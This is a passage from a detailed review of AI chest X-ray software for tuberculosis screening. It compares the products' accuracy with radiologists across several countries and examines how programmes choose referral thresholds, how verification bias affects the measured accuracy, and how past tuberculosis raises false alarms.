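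Its reference standard, a single Xpert test, also misses some people whom a culture would identify, and the study counts them as healthy. Faiz Ahmad Khan, another of the panel's evaluators, and his colleagues used a stricter standard, two sputum cultures per person, in a prospective study of 2,198 people at a hospital in Karachi, Pakistan, published in 2020. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* (Geric, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives the AUCs as 0.92 for qXR and 0.87 for CAD4TB. The same versions had scored 0.94 and 0.92 among patients in Nepal and Cameroon, with Xpert as the standard. The patients differed too, so the stricter test may account for only part of the drop. Kazemzadeh and colleagues say both products met WHO's target in Karachi. Meeting a fixed target doesn't show whether a radiologist would have done better on the same X-rays, and neither do the AUCs,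 which only compare the products with one another.

The Karachi data show a limit on what software can find. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available, deep learning-based chest X-ray interpretation software* (2022), Tavaziva, Majidulla and colleagues later ran Lunit's product on X-rays from the same study, 269 of them from people with a positive culture. At a threshold of 45 out of 100, the highest of the three the company recommended, the software caught 86.6% of these people and cleared 69.9% of the rest. Lowering the threshold to 15 caught about four more cases but would have sent about 230 more healthy people for a test. About 32 people with tuberculosis scored below 15. A study with verification bias would probably have missed most of them and reported a higher sensitivity.

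In Lusaka, where 649 of the 1,827 participants had HIV, Kazemzadeh and colleagues could also compare software and readers separately for people with the virus. These are the results at the high-sensitivity threshold:

| | Sensitivity, HIV-negative | Specificity, HIV-negative | Sensitivity, HIV-positive | Specificity, HIV-positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 90% | 72% | 82% | 65% |
| Radiologists, average | 83% | 83% | 66% | 80% |

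The software and the radiologists both did worse on people with HIV, but the radiologists' sensitivity fell by 17 percentage points and the software's by eight. Kazemzadeh and colleagues suggest that AI could be particularly useful in this group, and the results give that some support. Among people with HIV, the software found about 12 more cases than the average radiologist but led to about 87 more unnecessary tests, or seven per extra case. Among people without HIV, it led to about 14 more unnecessary tests per extra case.

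In people with HIV, the software caught more cases than the radiologists but was 15 percentage points less specific, and radiologists told to flag more X-rays would also have caught more cases. Only 72 people in the study had both HIV and tuberculosis, so a different result in a few patients would shift the percentages. The radiologists were in India, and radiologists who see many patients with HIV might have done better.

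### A stronger reader changes the verdict

The Dhaka study pooled three people's readings, in effect treating them as one human reader. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021), in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, used two separate readers. One was an expert who had worked for more than 30 years at the lung hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam, and the other was an intermediate reader with five years' experience at a provincial lung hospital. Both read the same 1,032 X-rays, 133 of which came from people with a positive Xpert result. The researchers matched each product's sensitivity first to one reader and then to the other.

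| Specificity | At the expert's sensitivity (95.5%) | At the intermediate reader's sensitivity (82.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 42.2% | 57.1% |
| qXR | 48.7% | 65.9% |
| Genki (DeepTek, India) | 46.3% | 63.2% |
| CAD4TB | 45.3% | 65.6% |
| JF CXR-1 | 41.0% | 57.8% |
| ChestEye (Oxipit, Lithuania) | 40.8% | 50.9% |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 38.7% | 65.1% |
| InferRead DR | 26.5% | 57.0% |
| Five other products | 6.3–23.1% | 20.6–45.3% |

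Lunit's product was eight points better than the intermediate reader and three and a half points worse than the expert on the same images. InferRead DR matched the intermediate reader and trailed the expert by almost 16 points. A buyer who saw only the right-hand column would think seven products were about as good as a radiologist or better.

Codlin and colleagues concluded that six products performed on a par with the expert and that none was significantly better. They also concluded that qXR, CAD4TB and Lunit's product were significantly better than the intermediate reader. "On a par" means only that the data did not prove a difference. For Lunit's product, the counts are compatible with a result from about eight points worse than the expert to one point better. The researchers did not define how much worse a product could be and still count as equal.

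The researchers may also have been too cautious about qXR. They called its 6.5-point lead over the expert close to significant, apparently because the two confidence intervals (the ranges of values that fit the data) just touched. That is a stricter rule than an ordinary test, which, applied to the published counts, suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times if the two were equally good. With 12 products in the comparison, a lucky result is more likely than that figure implies, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive. The match to the expert also depends on very few people, because the expert missed only six of the 133 cases. If the expert had missed three or nine, every threshold in that column would have been different.

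All the specificities are low because of how the images were chosen. They came from mobile screening events where a radiologist read each X-ray on the spot and normally sent people for a sputum test only if it looked abnormal. The researchers included everyone who tested positive, a random 60% of those the radiologist had flagged but who tested negative, and 65 people who were tested despite a normal X-ray. One human reader had therefore already flagged nearly every X-ray in the set, and a third of the people had had tuberculosis before, which can leave misleading scars. Codlin and colleagues argue that this made the set equally hard for software and readers. It may have been harder for the readers, because humans may tend to raise the same false alarms as one another, and the set is full of one human reader's false alarms.

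Google's earlier study across ten countries showed that readers can differ in how readily they call an X-ray positive, as well as in skill. Kazemzadeh, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning Detection of Active Pulmonary Tuberculosis at Chest Radiography*, tested the software on existing X-rays from 1,236 people in China, India, the United States and Zambia, 17% of whom had active tuberculosis. Laboratory results confirmed the positive cases. At a threshold fixed in advance, the software had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, while nine radiologists in India averaged 75% and 84%.

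The preprint of *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (Kazemzadeh, Yu and colleagues, 2021) also includes results for five radiologists in the United States. Their median sensitivity was 84% and their median specificity 71%, and the same software at the same threshold scored higher on both. The researchers explain the difference between the two groups of radiologists by their circumstances: those in India have to avoid sending an overwhelming number of people for tests, while those in the United States see little tuberculosis and want to prevent outbreaks. This is plausible, though with five American readers it is hard to separate national habits from individual ones.

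One analysis used the Indian and Zambian X-rays to match the software to each of the 14 radiologists separately, first on sensitivity and then on specificity. The software was non-inferior in 50 of the 56 comparisons. Four of the six exceptions involved American radiologists reading the Zambian X-rays, most of which an older CAD product had already flagged as abnormal.

Three choices in this study affect how strong its evidence is. The main test allowed a margin of ten points, twice the margin in the later Zambian study, so a five-point shortfall in specificity that passed here would have failed there. The Chinese and American images paired tuberculosis cases with normal X-rays, which are easy to clear, and the Indian radiologists cleared 96% to 99% of the healthy people in those sets but caught only 53% to 65% of the cases. The team also dropped a tenth Indian radiologist who had flagged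 far fewer X-rays than the others, so as not to understate what radiologists can do. This made the comparison harder for the software, but also less like a real service, which has to work with the readers it has.

When the Dhaka study came out in a medical journal in August 2021, Stop TB Partnership's press release, *The results are in* (2021), announced that AI had "by far outperformed experienced human radiologists". That is a fair description of qXR and CAD4TB, but InferRead DR and JF CXR-1 led the three radiologists by only 1.6 to 3.3 points at the two useful settings. "Experienced" is also generous, since one of the radiologists had been in the job for only a year. Four months later, Codlin and colleagues published the narrower finding, from Vietnam, that half of the 12 products were on a par with an expert. The two results are compatible because the studies used different readers. The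 Vietnamese result is more useful to a country deciding whether to replace its own readers, because it covers two levels of skill.

### Screening

There is less evidence on people who have not sought care, and it is less favourable to the software. Geric and colleagues describe an evidence review for the WHO guideline in which the three reviewed products had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in screening. At the same sensitivity as expert radiologists, all three cleared fewer healthy people, and at the same specificity they caught fewer cases. This matched comparison is less favourable to the software than the panel's overlapping ranges. However, the human readers were experts, and the versions of CAD4TB and qXR were older than those used in Dhaka and Vietnam.

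The 12-product study drew its X-rays from community screening, but about 13% of the people in its selected set had tuberculosis. The original screening events recorded 152 positive tests among 20,680 people, or 0.7%. Seven products had about the same AUC in people with and without symptoms, which is encouraging, but only about 29 of the 133 cases lacked all four standard symptoms.

A later study, *Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026), came closest to everyday screening. It tested Genki on X-rays from 1,466 adults at screening events in Ho Chi Minh City, of whom only 19.3% had symptoms and 58 (4.0%) had tuberculosis. The human readers were ten clinicians from ordinary public and private facilities, half of them with a certificate in radiology. When only abnormalities they thought were due to tuberculosis counted, the readers caught 79.0% of cases on average and cleared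 84.8% of people without tuberculosis. At the same sensitivity, Genki cleared 95.2%. When any abnormality counted, the readers caught 87.8% and cleared 66.3%, and Genki cleared 90.9%.

When any abnormality counted, Genki's lead was almost 25 points, more than any product managed in Dhaka, but the reference standard probably favors the software. At the events, a radiologist and qXR each read every X-ray, and only people flagged by at least one of them gave sputum. The researchers assumed that anyone both had cleared did not have tuberculosis. The data therefore include cases that only qXR caught but none that both missed. If Genki tends to notice what qXR notices, this gives it an advantage over the ten clinicians. Averaging ten readers of varying caution also lowers the human figure somewhat. The study is decent evidence that a good product beats ordinary clinicians in screening, but the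 true lead is probably smaller.

### Who ran the software

Developers' involvement in these studies varied widely and was smallest in the Dhaka study. Qin and colleagues ran the software themselves, four products on the Stop TB Partnership's own server and CAD4TB through its cloud version. The companies lent their products free and checked the quality of a small sample of images, but had no part in the design or analysis. The Partnership is itself an interested party, however. It funded the screening centres, employed four of the researchers and wrote the press release. Geric and colleagues note that its supply arm, the Global Drug Facility, listed two CAD products in its catalogue by 2023.

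In the 12-product study, Codlin and colleagues processed the images themselves for only qXR, CAD4TB and Genki. The other nine companies, including Lunit, received the X-rays and returned scores within a week, and did not receive the sputum results until they had done so. A company could have had its own radiologists look at the images and adjusted the scores. The researchers thought this unlikely, but they reported the two groups of products separately so that readers could give them different weight. Two further companies signed up and then withdrew. In the later Genki study, DeepTek itself processed the images and returned the scores.

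Google employees built the software and made up most of the research team in both Google studies. The Centre for Infectious Disease Research in Zambia was a partner in the Zambian study, and its laboratory did the sputum tests. The team also registered that study publicly in advance and fixed its thresholds and main tests before the data came in, which limits how much a developer can influence the result.

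The best evidence for the software comes from studies run without its makers. Independent researchers tested qXR and CAD4TB in Dhaka and Ho Chi Minh City, and the two products were at or near the top each time. A developer's help can make a study unlike ordinary use, even when nobody does anything improper. Before the main study in Lusaka, Google's team tried its software on 493 patients in a pilot and used the results to choose the thresholds, which few programmes could do. Even so, the software caught 87% of the cases at the threshold the team had chosen with WHO's 90% sensitivity target in mind.

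## Choosing the score at which a person is sent for testing

Researchers who compare software with radiologists can adjust the software's threshold afterwards until the two match, but a screening programme has to choose its threshold before it X-rays anyone, usually without knowing how people with tuberculosis in that town or clinic will score. WHO told programmes to work out their own thresholds, and the difficulty of doing so explains much of what has happened since.

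### What moves with the threshold

Call the threshold *t* and the prevalence among the people screened *p*. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on *t*, and so does the referral rate, the share of everyone screened who has to give sputum:

referral rate(*t*) = *p* × sensitivity(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity(*t*))

As *t* rises, sensitivity and the referral rate fall or stay the same, while specificity rises or stays the same. In the earlier example of screening at 1% prevalence, 3,960 of the 4,050 people referred were healthy, so a screening programme's laboratory workload depends almost entirely on specificity.

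A programme choosing between two threshold scores needs to know how many tests the higher one avoids for each additional case it misses. People who score between the two are tested only under the lower threshold. If 2% of them have tuberculosis, the higher threshold misses one more case for every 50 tests it avoids.

Some programmes set the threshold with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), and the usual advice is to choose the score at which it is highest. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same value as a percentage point of specificity. Among 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, a point of sensitivity finds one more case and a point of specificity saves 99 tests, so maximising the index means missing a case only if that saves about 99 tests. At a clinic with 15% prevalence, it means missing a case to save about six. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan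 and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on thresholds, makes the same objection to manufacturers' defaults and to the midpoint of 0.5, since each has a built-in trade-off that nobody chose for the particular programme.

### The calibration study that WHO proposed

In April 2021, a month after the recommendation, a toolkit gave programmes a way to measure these quantities for themselves. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is for programmes that have already decided to use the software, so the study it describes has no human reader in it. The main version works like this:

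1. The team decides where, and on whom, it will use the software. A city hospital, a health centre for miners and a rural screening campaign may each need a separate study.
2. The team invites everyone aged 15 or over whom the programme would normally screen, one after another. It can leave out pregnant women.
3. Each participant has an X-ray, which the software scores, and gives one or two sputum samples for a laboratory test. Everyone gives sputum, whatever their score or symptoms.
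4. The team uploads the scores and test results to an online tool, along with the size of the population, the prevalence and the price of a test.
5. For every possible threshold, the tool calculates sensitivity, specificity, the numbers of cases found and missed, and the cost of testing.
6. The team picks a threshold.

The number of participants depends on how precisely the team wants to estimate the sensitivity. WHO's figures allow an error of five percentage points either way, which requires *n* = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / 0.05² people with tuberculosis, where *Se* is the sensitivity the team expects and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Dividing *n* by the prevalence gives the number of people to recruit.

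| Expected sensitivity | People with tuberculosis needed | Recruits at 20% prevalence | Recruits at 2% | Recruits at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 138 | 690 | 6,900 | 27,600 |
| 80% | 246 | 1,230 | 12,300 | 49,200 |
| 70% | 323 | 1,615 | 16,150 | 64,600 |

A busy tuberculosis clinic could manage 690 people, but screening at 2% prevalence would require 6,900 tests. These would cost about $90,000 at WHO's assumed price of $13 per molecular test. In WHO's example study, two sites can each process ten tests a day, 20 days a month, so testing 6,900 people would take 17 months. WHO accepts that the cost may be prohibitive where prevalence is below 1%, and all the African prevalence surveys found prevalence below that level.

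Even a threshold based on 138 cases is imprecise. At 90% sensitivity, about 14 of the cases score below it, so its position depends on the scores of those few people. With an error of five percentage points either way, the programme may be missing between 5% and 15% of cases.

A cheaper version uses people whose test results are already on file. The team selects 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without, then runs the software on their old X-rays. WHO warns that it is hard to make such a sample representative. It also rules out using clinic patients' records to calibrate community screening, because those patients tend to have more advanced disease.

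WHO illustrates the final choice with an invented prison service. Its figures imply about 100,000 inmates, 3,000 of them with tuberculosis, and a price of $20 per test. At a threshold of 10 out of 100, the service would miss 14 cases and spend $1.83 million, or $614 for each case found. At a threshold of 99, it would miss 93% of the cases and spend $62,585, or $327 for each case found.

The low threshold finds about 16 times as many cases for less than twice the average cost per case. But at a threshold of 10 the service refers nearly 92,000 of its inmates for testing, so the software rules out few people. Testing the remaining 8,000 or so would cost about $167,000 and find the last 14 cases, at roughly $12,000 each. A team needs the cost of each additional case to decide where to set the threshold, and the tool's listed outputs include only the average. WHO also observes that the costs of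 unnecessary tests appear clearly in the results, while those of missed diagnoses are "less concrete".

### Borrowing a threshold from somewhere else

The shortcut of using the manufacturer's threshold, or one from a published study, can give very poor results. The best evidence of this is *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024), which tested 12 products on X-rays from South Africa's national survey of 2017 to 2019. The X-rays came from 258 people with a positive culture or Xpert result and a random 516 without one. The products ran on the Stop TB Partnership's server or a cloud server, where the developers had no access to the images.

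At a score of 0.5, the midpoint that some manufacturers recommend, Nexus CXR (a South African product built on a Google model) caught 89.1% of the cases. JF CXR-2 caught 86.0%, qXR 80.6% and Lunit's product 80.2%. ChestEye and XrayAME, from the Belgian company Epcon, caught fewer than half. The researchers then looked for the threshold at which each product came closest to WHO's two targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. These are the results for five of the 12:

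| Product | Threshold nearest 90% sensitivity | Specificity there | Threshold nearest 70% specificity | Sensitivity there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 0.07 | 67.7% | 0.09 | 89.5% |
| Nexus CXR | 0.48 | 67.1% | 0.54 | 88.8% |
| qXR | 0.18 | 62.3% | 0.32 | 86.8% |
| CAD4TB | 3 out of 100 | 55.7% | 12 out of 100 | 81.0% |
| XrayAME | 0.02 | 36.9% | 0.13 | 68.6% |

Specificity at the first of these thresholds ranged from 32.5% to 67.7% across all 12 products. The lowest figure, for RADIFY from South Africa, overstates its specificity at 90% sensitivity, because the closest it came to that sensitivity was 82.6%.

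Lunit's product and Nexus rank people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.902 and 0.897, but one needs a threshold of 0.07 and the other 0.48 to perform similarly. If a country used both products with the same threshold, clinics using one would send a quite different share of people for testing than clinics using the other.

Small changes to a threshold near the bottom of the scale can also matter a lot. Qin and colleagues modelled a population of 9,000 people with 2% prevalence. Raising Lunit's threshold from 0.07 to 0.09 would save about 220 tests and miss less than one more case. Raising CAD4TB's threshold from 3 to 12, on a scale of 0 to 100, would save about 1,330 tests and miss 16 more cases, or 83 tests saved for each extra case missed.

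The same product can also need a different threshold in another country. In the Dhaka study, CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50, but the same version at that threshold would have caught 64.0% of the South African cases. In the Vietnamese comparison of 12 products, qXR, InferRead DR and CAD4TB each had a threshold at which it caught more than 95% of cases. In South Africa, the same versions at those thresholds would have caught 83% of cases with qXR, 76% with InferRead DR and 66% with CAD4TB.

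Scott (2025) found similarly low thresholds when pooling community screening studies with 20,770 participants. Catching 90% of cases required a threshold of 5, which gave a specificity of 44.9%. Raising the threshold to 10 increased specificity to 54.1% but reduced sensitivity to 85%.

### How three programmes chose

Marquez, Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of chest X-ray with computer-aided detection*, studied a large project in the Philippines that used qXR to decide who should have a molecular test. According to Chen and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. That would have meant 23% fewer tests but more than twice as many missed cases. Chen and colleagues call these figures "pseudo-estimates" because the project tested few of the people whom the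 software cleared. The real shares of missed cases are probably higher at both thresholds.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) also had to choose a score for its mobile X-ray truck in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe what the Tondo team did instead of using WHO's toolkit, which they call the most rigorous approach but think is impractical for some programmes.

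Before the software arrived, radiologists on the truck had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. The team ran CAD4TB on the same 641 X-rays and found that the 224th-highest score was 27.03. It rounded this down to a threshold of 25, to start on the cautious side. The truck screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 samples a day from it, so the team could refer about 35% at most. In the first two weeks the software referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%), so the team raised the threshold to 28, and the referral rate settled at around 33%.

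This method is quick and needs no new sputum tests, but it ensures only that the software refers as many people as the radiologists did. The team hoped it would also make the software about as sensitive as the radiologists. It does not ensure this, because the 224 people with the highest scores may not be the 224 whom the radiologists picked.

After nearly eight months the team had better information. Of 473 samples from people who scored 28 to 31, seven were positive (1.5%). Of 347 from people who scored 32 to 35, 12 were positive (3.5%). The team raised the threshold again, to 32. Carnimeo and colleagues report how many tests and cases lay above each possible threshold, starting from 340 cases that scored 28 or more. Working through their counts gives the price of each further step:

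| Change in threshold | Tests saved | Cases lost | Tests saved per case lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| 32 to 40 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| 40 to 50 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| 50 to 60 | 215 | 39 | 6 |

The manufacturer recommended a threshold score of 60 for this version of CAD4TB. That would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases (25.9%), which the team judged unacceptable. Their judgement seems right, because the last step up to 60 misses one more person with tuberculosis for every six extra tests saved.

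The step from 28 to 32 is easier to defend, though the team did not have to take it, because the referral rate was already within the laboratory's limit. That limit also depended partly on the budget, since the team had bought two extra Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them. At WHO's price of $13 per test, the 402 tests would have cost about $5,200, or about $750 for each of the seven cases.

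The share of people screened who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the change. Losing seven of 340 cases would lower 4.9% only to about 4.8%, so most of the fall must have another cause, perhaps a change in the neighbourhoods the truck visited.

The rural South African survey mentioned earlier instead used a very low threshold. The team chose 25 on an older version of CAD4TB to find as many cases as possible (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021, *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*). About six in ten participants had to give sputum, and it took roughly 60 tests to find each case. In Tondo, a threshold of 25 on a newer version referred fewer than four in ten, which is one sign that a threshold does not carry over from one version or population to another.

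Both programmes applied one threshold to everybody. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether separate thresholds by age and sex would find more people with tuberculosis using the same number of tests. The team screened 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR, in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs, and for most of the study asked everyone who scored 0.1 or more for sputum. Men were about four times as likely as women to test positive. People over 40 were much more likely than younger people to have an abnormal X-ray but no more likely to have tuberculosis, so a given score was weaker evidence of tuberculosis in an older person.

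The researchers would offer a test wherever the chance of a positive result reached about 2%, or one case per 50 tests. The score that matched this chance was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. Together, these four thresholds cleared 96.1% of the people without tuberculosis and caught an estimated 76.9% of the cases. A single threshold of 0.65 cleared the same share of people without tuberculosis and caught an estimated 75.0% of the cases.

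That is about two more people in every hundred with tuberculosis, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). When the researchers set the threshold at a 1% probability, the gain was 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Setting thresholds by age alone did not help consistently. Of the 382 confirmed cases, 272 scored 0.9 or higher and would have been sent for testing under any of these rules. The choice of rule could affect only the few cases with scores in the middle of the scale.

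A programme could use a statistical model that combines the score with other information about each person. Chen and colleagues describe one that added age, sex, HIV status and previous tuberculosis, and it raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity. Nobody has yet fixed that model in advance and tested it on new patients, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### The cases nobody tested for

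All these figures for missed cases depend on what the researchers knew about people who scored below the threshold. Suppose a programme X-rays 10,000 people and the software flags 1,000. All 1,000 give sputum, and 50 have tuberculosis. The programme also tests sputum from a random 900 of the 9,000 people the software cleared, and two of them have tuberculosis.

| | Flagged, all tested | Cleared, sample tested | Cleared, estimate for all |
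|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 |
| With tuberculosis | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| Without tuberculosis | 950 | 898 | 8,980 |

Among the people tested, the software caught 50 of 52 cases, a sensitivity of 96%. The two it missed were in the sample of people it had cleared. Each person in that sample represents ten, so the programme should expect about 20 cases among everyone cleared, which lowers the estimated sensitivity to 50 of 70, or about 71%. A programme that tested none of the cleared people would find only the 50 cases the software caught and could report a sensitivity of 100%.

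Verification bias lowers measured specificity because many healthy people with clear lungs are never tested. Among the people tested, the software cleared 898 of the 1,848 without tuberculosis, or 49%. Among all 10,000 people, it cleared 8,980 of the 9,930 without tuberculosis, or 90%. The same omission lowered specificity in the WHO panel's screening evaluations.

This matters for the South African comparison, because the survey took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Qin and colleagues expect both their sensitivity and their specificity estimates to be too high for the general population. They are probably right about sensitivity, but the example suggests that their specificity estimate is too low, and the Ugandan data support this. In Uganda, qXR cleared about 84% of the people without tuberculosis at a threshold of 0.1, while in the South African sample it cleared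 62.3% even at the higher threshold of 0.18.

The weighted figure of 71% is uncertain because it rests on two cases. Two cases in 900 are compatible with about 2 to 72 cases among the 9,000, which puts the sensitivity between 41% and 95%. Narrowing that range would take thousands more tests on people who almost certainly do not have the disease. The weighting also works only if the 900 are a random sample. If the programme instead tested the cleared people who were coughing, tuberculosis would be more common among them than among the rest, and multiplying by ten would overstate the number of missed cases.

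In Uganda, the screening team took no sputum from people who scored below 0.1, who made up 83% of everyone screened, so Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis. When they assumed 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study, the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 had a sensitivity of 79.1%. When they assumed 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, the sensitivity was 65.6% and the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83. The two assumptions differ by fewer than 90 people with tuberculosis among the 43,886 who scored below 0.1.

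The Tondo figures have the same weakness. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising the threshold cannot increase sensitivity in the same group, so the two figures either come from different groups or were swapped. Both figures count only people who were tested, and people who scored below the threshold were tested mainly if they reported symptoms. While the threshold was 28, about 5,400 people scored below it. If 1% of them had undetected tuberculosis, the screening missed 54 people in addition to the 392 it found, and its sensitivity was about 88%.

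The estimate of what the team gave up between 28 and 32 is much more reliable, because it had tested nearly everyone in that band. The comparison in Uganda is also more reliable, because the gain from separate thresholds stayed between 1.6 and 2.0 points whatever the researchers assumed about the lowest scorers. A programme can therefore learn a lot cheaply by starting with a low threshold, testing everyone above it and raising it if the tests near the bottom find little tuberculosis, although this won't show whether it should have started even lower.

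Choosing the score requires test results from a sample of the people the software cleared, or a statistical method that estimates the missing results. Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues tried to set thresholds using a national prevalence survey in Lesotho in which not everyone had given sputum (*Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*). Chen and colleagues report that the estimated prevalence went from 0.83% to 2.72% depending on how the researchers accounted for the untested people. In a population of 10,000, those estimates correspond to 83 and 272 people with tuberculosis. A threshold that found 75 of them would have a sensitivity of 90% by the first estimate and 28% by the second.

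Testing everyone would remove verification bias, but a calibration study would still depend on the accuracy of its test. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Macpherson and colleagues (2025) of people who lived with a tuberculosis patient, in which one routine sputum sample, tested with Xpert, detected only seven of the 23 who had the disease at the start. Further samples or later follow-up found tuberculosis in more than 30% of those with a high score and a negative routine test. With only 23 cases, all household contacts, these figures are rough. Still, a calibration study that relied on one such test would count many people with tuberculosis as false alarms, and the team might wrongly raise the threshold as a result.

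Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, with data from the rural South African survey. They used a latent class model, which treats nobody's true disease status as known and infers it from the pattern of results on several imperfect tests. The model's reliability depends on assumptions about how the tests' errors are correlated. Those assumptions are hard to check, so the model is a poor substitute for testing sputum from some of the people who scored low.

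### Who decides who is missed

*Tweaking algorithms* (David, Onno and colleagues, 2024) treats the adjustment of tuberculosis software as a political matter as well as a technical one. The argument is strong for thresholds, because whoever sets the threshold decides how many people with tuberculosis go home without a test. Accuracy data can show the trade-offs at each threshold, but not which trade-off is right. In Uganda, the rule that found the most cases for the money would test a man of 25 who scores 0.5 and send home a woman of 60 who scores 0.8. A programme could reasonably prefer to miss the same share of women as of men, even if it found slightly fewer people overall. Chen and colleagues describe the threshold as a policy for allocating resources, and say that affected communities should help decide what level of performance is acceptable.

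Manufacturers, laboratories and project staff tend to choose the threshold. For their study of the Tondo thresholds, Carnimeo and colleagues interviewed ten health workers and five people from MSF and the national tuberculosis programme, but none of the residents screened at the truck. Several staff members accepted that any screening method misses some people. One thought it reasonable to do nothing about someone with a negative result and mild symptoms, because tuberculosis would make the symptoms persist and the person could be found later. Another stressed that results had to come back quickly because people in Tondo move away so often. If residents are that hard to find a few days after a test, it is optimistic to expect them to return months later, and they bear the risk if they don't.

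Human readers also trade off the number of cases found against the number of tests used, but without saying so. A radiologist who calls an X-ray "possibly tuberculosis" is applying an unwritten cut-off, and the Indian and American radiologists in Google's ten-country study applied noticeably different ones. In a 2022 screening project in Vietnamese district clinics, software and doctors both read every X-ray. The counts in Innes, Martinez and colleagues (2023), *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, show that the software flagged 14.1% of people between July and September and the doctors 7.8%. In the next three months the software flagged 16.3% and the doctors 11.1%. The patients may have changed, and one more clinic joined, but the doctors' share rose by about two-fifths and the software's by only a sixth. The doctors had therefore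 probably also become quicker to call an X-ray suspicious, without any committee discussing how many cases that would find or how many tests it would use.

The team in Tondo chose its first threshold to reproduce its radiologists' 35% referral rate. Because the threshold was a number, the staff could debate it, look at the positive tests near it and change it. According to Carnimeo and colleagues, this made the staff more confident in the software. David and colleagues also found that being able to adjust the threshold eased users' concerns.

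The reply is right that the trade-off existed before software replaced readers, but it does less to settle who should make it. A written threshold helps outsiders judge that choice only if the programme also publishes an honest estimate of the cases it misses. Software with a fixed threshold is also more likely to repeat a mistake. Two radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow, so if one clears a person, the other may send that person for testing the following year. If the truck comes back with the same software and threshold, it will clear the person again unless the disease has advanced far enough to raise the score above the threshold.

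## Where accuracy changed with the people screened

A threshold that works for one group of people works for another only if the software scores both groups similarly. The new group may include many people without tuberculosis whose lungs look diseased, and their high scores cause false alarms. Or its tuberculosis patients may have lungs that look almost normal, and the software misses them because their scores are low.

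If moving to a new place shifted everybody's scores up or down together, a new threshold would fix the problem. But when healthy people's scores rise or patients' scores fall, the two groups overlap more and the AUC drops. Every threshold then has lower sensitivity or lower specificity than before. Local calibration can find the best threshold for the new place, but it can't restore the AUC.

### Scars and false alarms

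Tuberculosis can leave permanent marks on the lungs, such as bands of scar tissue and shrunken areas, even after treatment has killed the bacteria. Active disease can look similar, and a single X-ray often cannot show whether a mark is old or new.

Kagujje and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Digital Chest X-ray Reading Technologies for Triage*, studied 1,884 people aged 15 and over who had at least one symptom and an Xpert result, of whom 452 had had tuberculosis before. For each of two products, they chose the single threshold that caught 90% of cases in the whole group, then measured accuracy separately in people with and without previous tuberculosis.

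| | Sensitivity, no past tuberculosis | Specificity, no past tuberculosis | Sensitivity, past tuberculosis | Specificity, past tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | 90.5% | 60.3% | 89.3% | 24.0% |
| qXR | 89.7% | 61.8% | 94.6% | 22.2% |

Among people previously treated for tuberculosis, both products still caught about nine in ten cases but cleared fewer than one in four of those who did not currently have the disease. Of the 452 people in this group, 56 tested positive. CAD4TB would have sent about 351 people for a sputum test and cleared about 101 (22%), including six of the 56 who tested positive. It would have cleared 52% of the people who had never had tuberculosis.

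Codlin and colleagues also found lower accuracy in people with past tuberculosis for most of the 12 products they tested. Chen and colleagues reported that, in the South African survey of 12 products, qXR's specificity at a threshold score of 0.5 was 87.3% in people without past tuberculosis and 37.3% in people with it. People with past tuberculosis also make up a large group in the places that most need screening. In the rural South African survey by Fehr and colleagues, about one adult in eight had had tuberculosis before.

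A higher threshold for previously treated people would reduce false alarms but miss more of those whose disease has come back. In the study by Kagujje and colleagues, 12.4% of previously treated people had tuberculosis. Chen and colleagues would rather have staff assess this group separately, by comparing the new X-ray with an earlier one and taking the patient's history. That seems sensible where a clinic keeps its images, but a mobile unit may have no earlier X-ray to compare.

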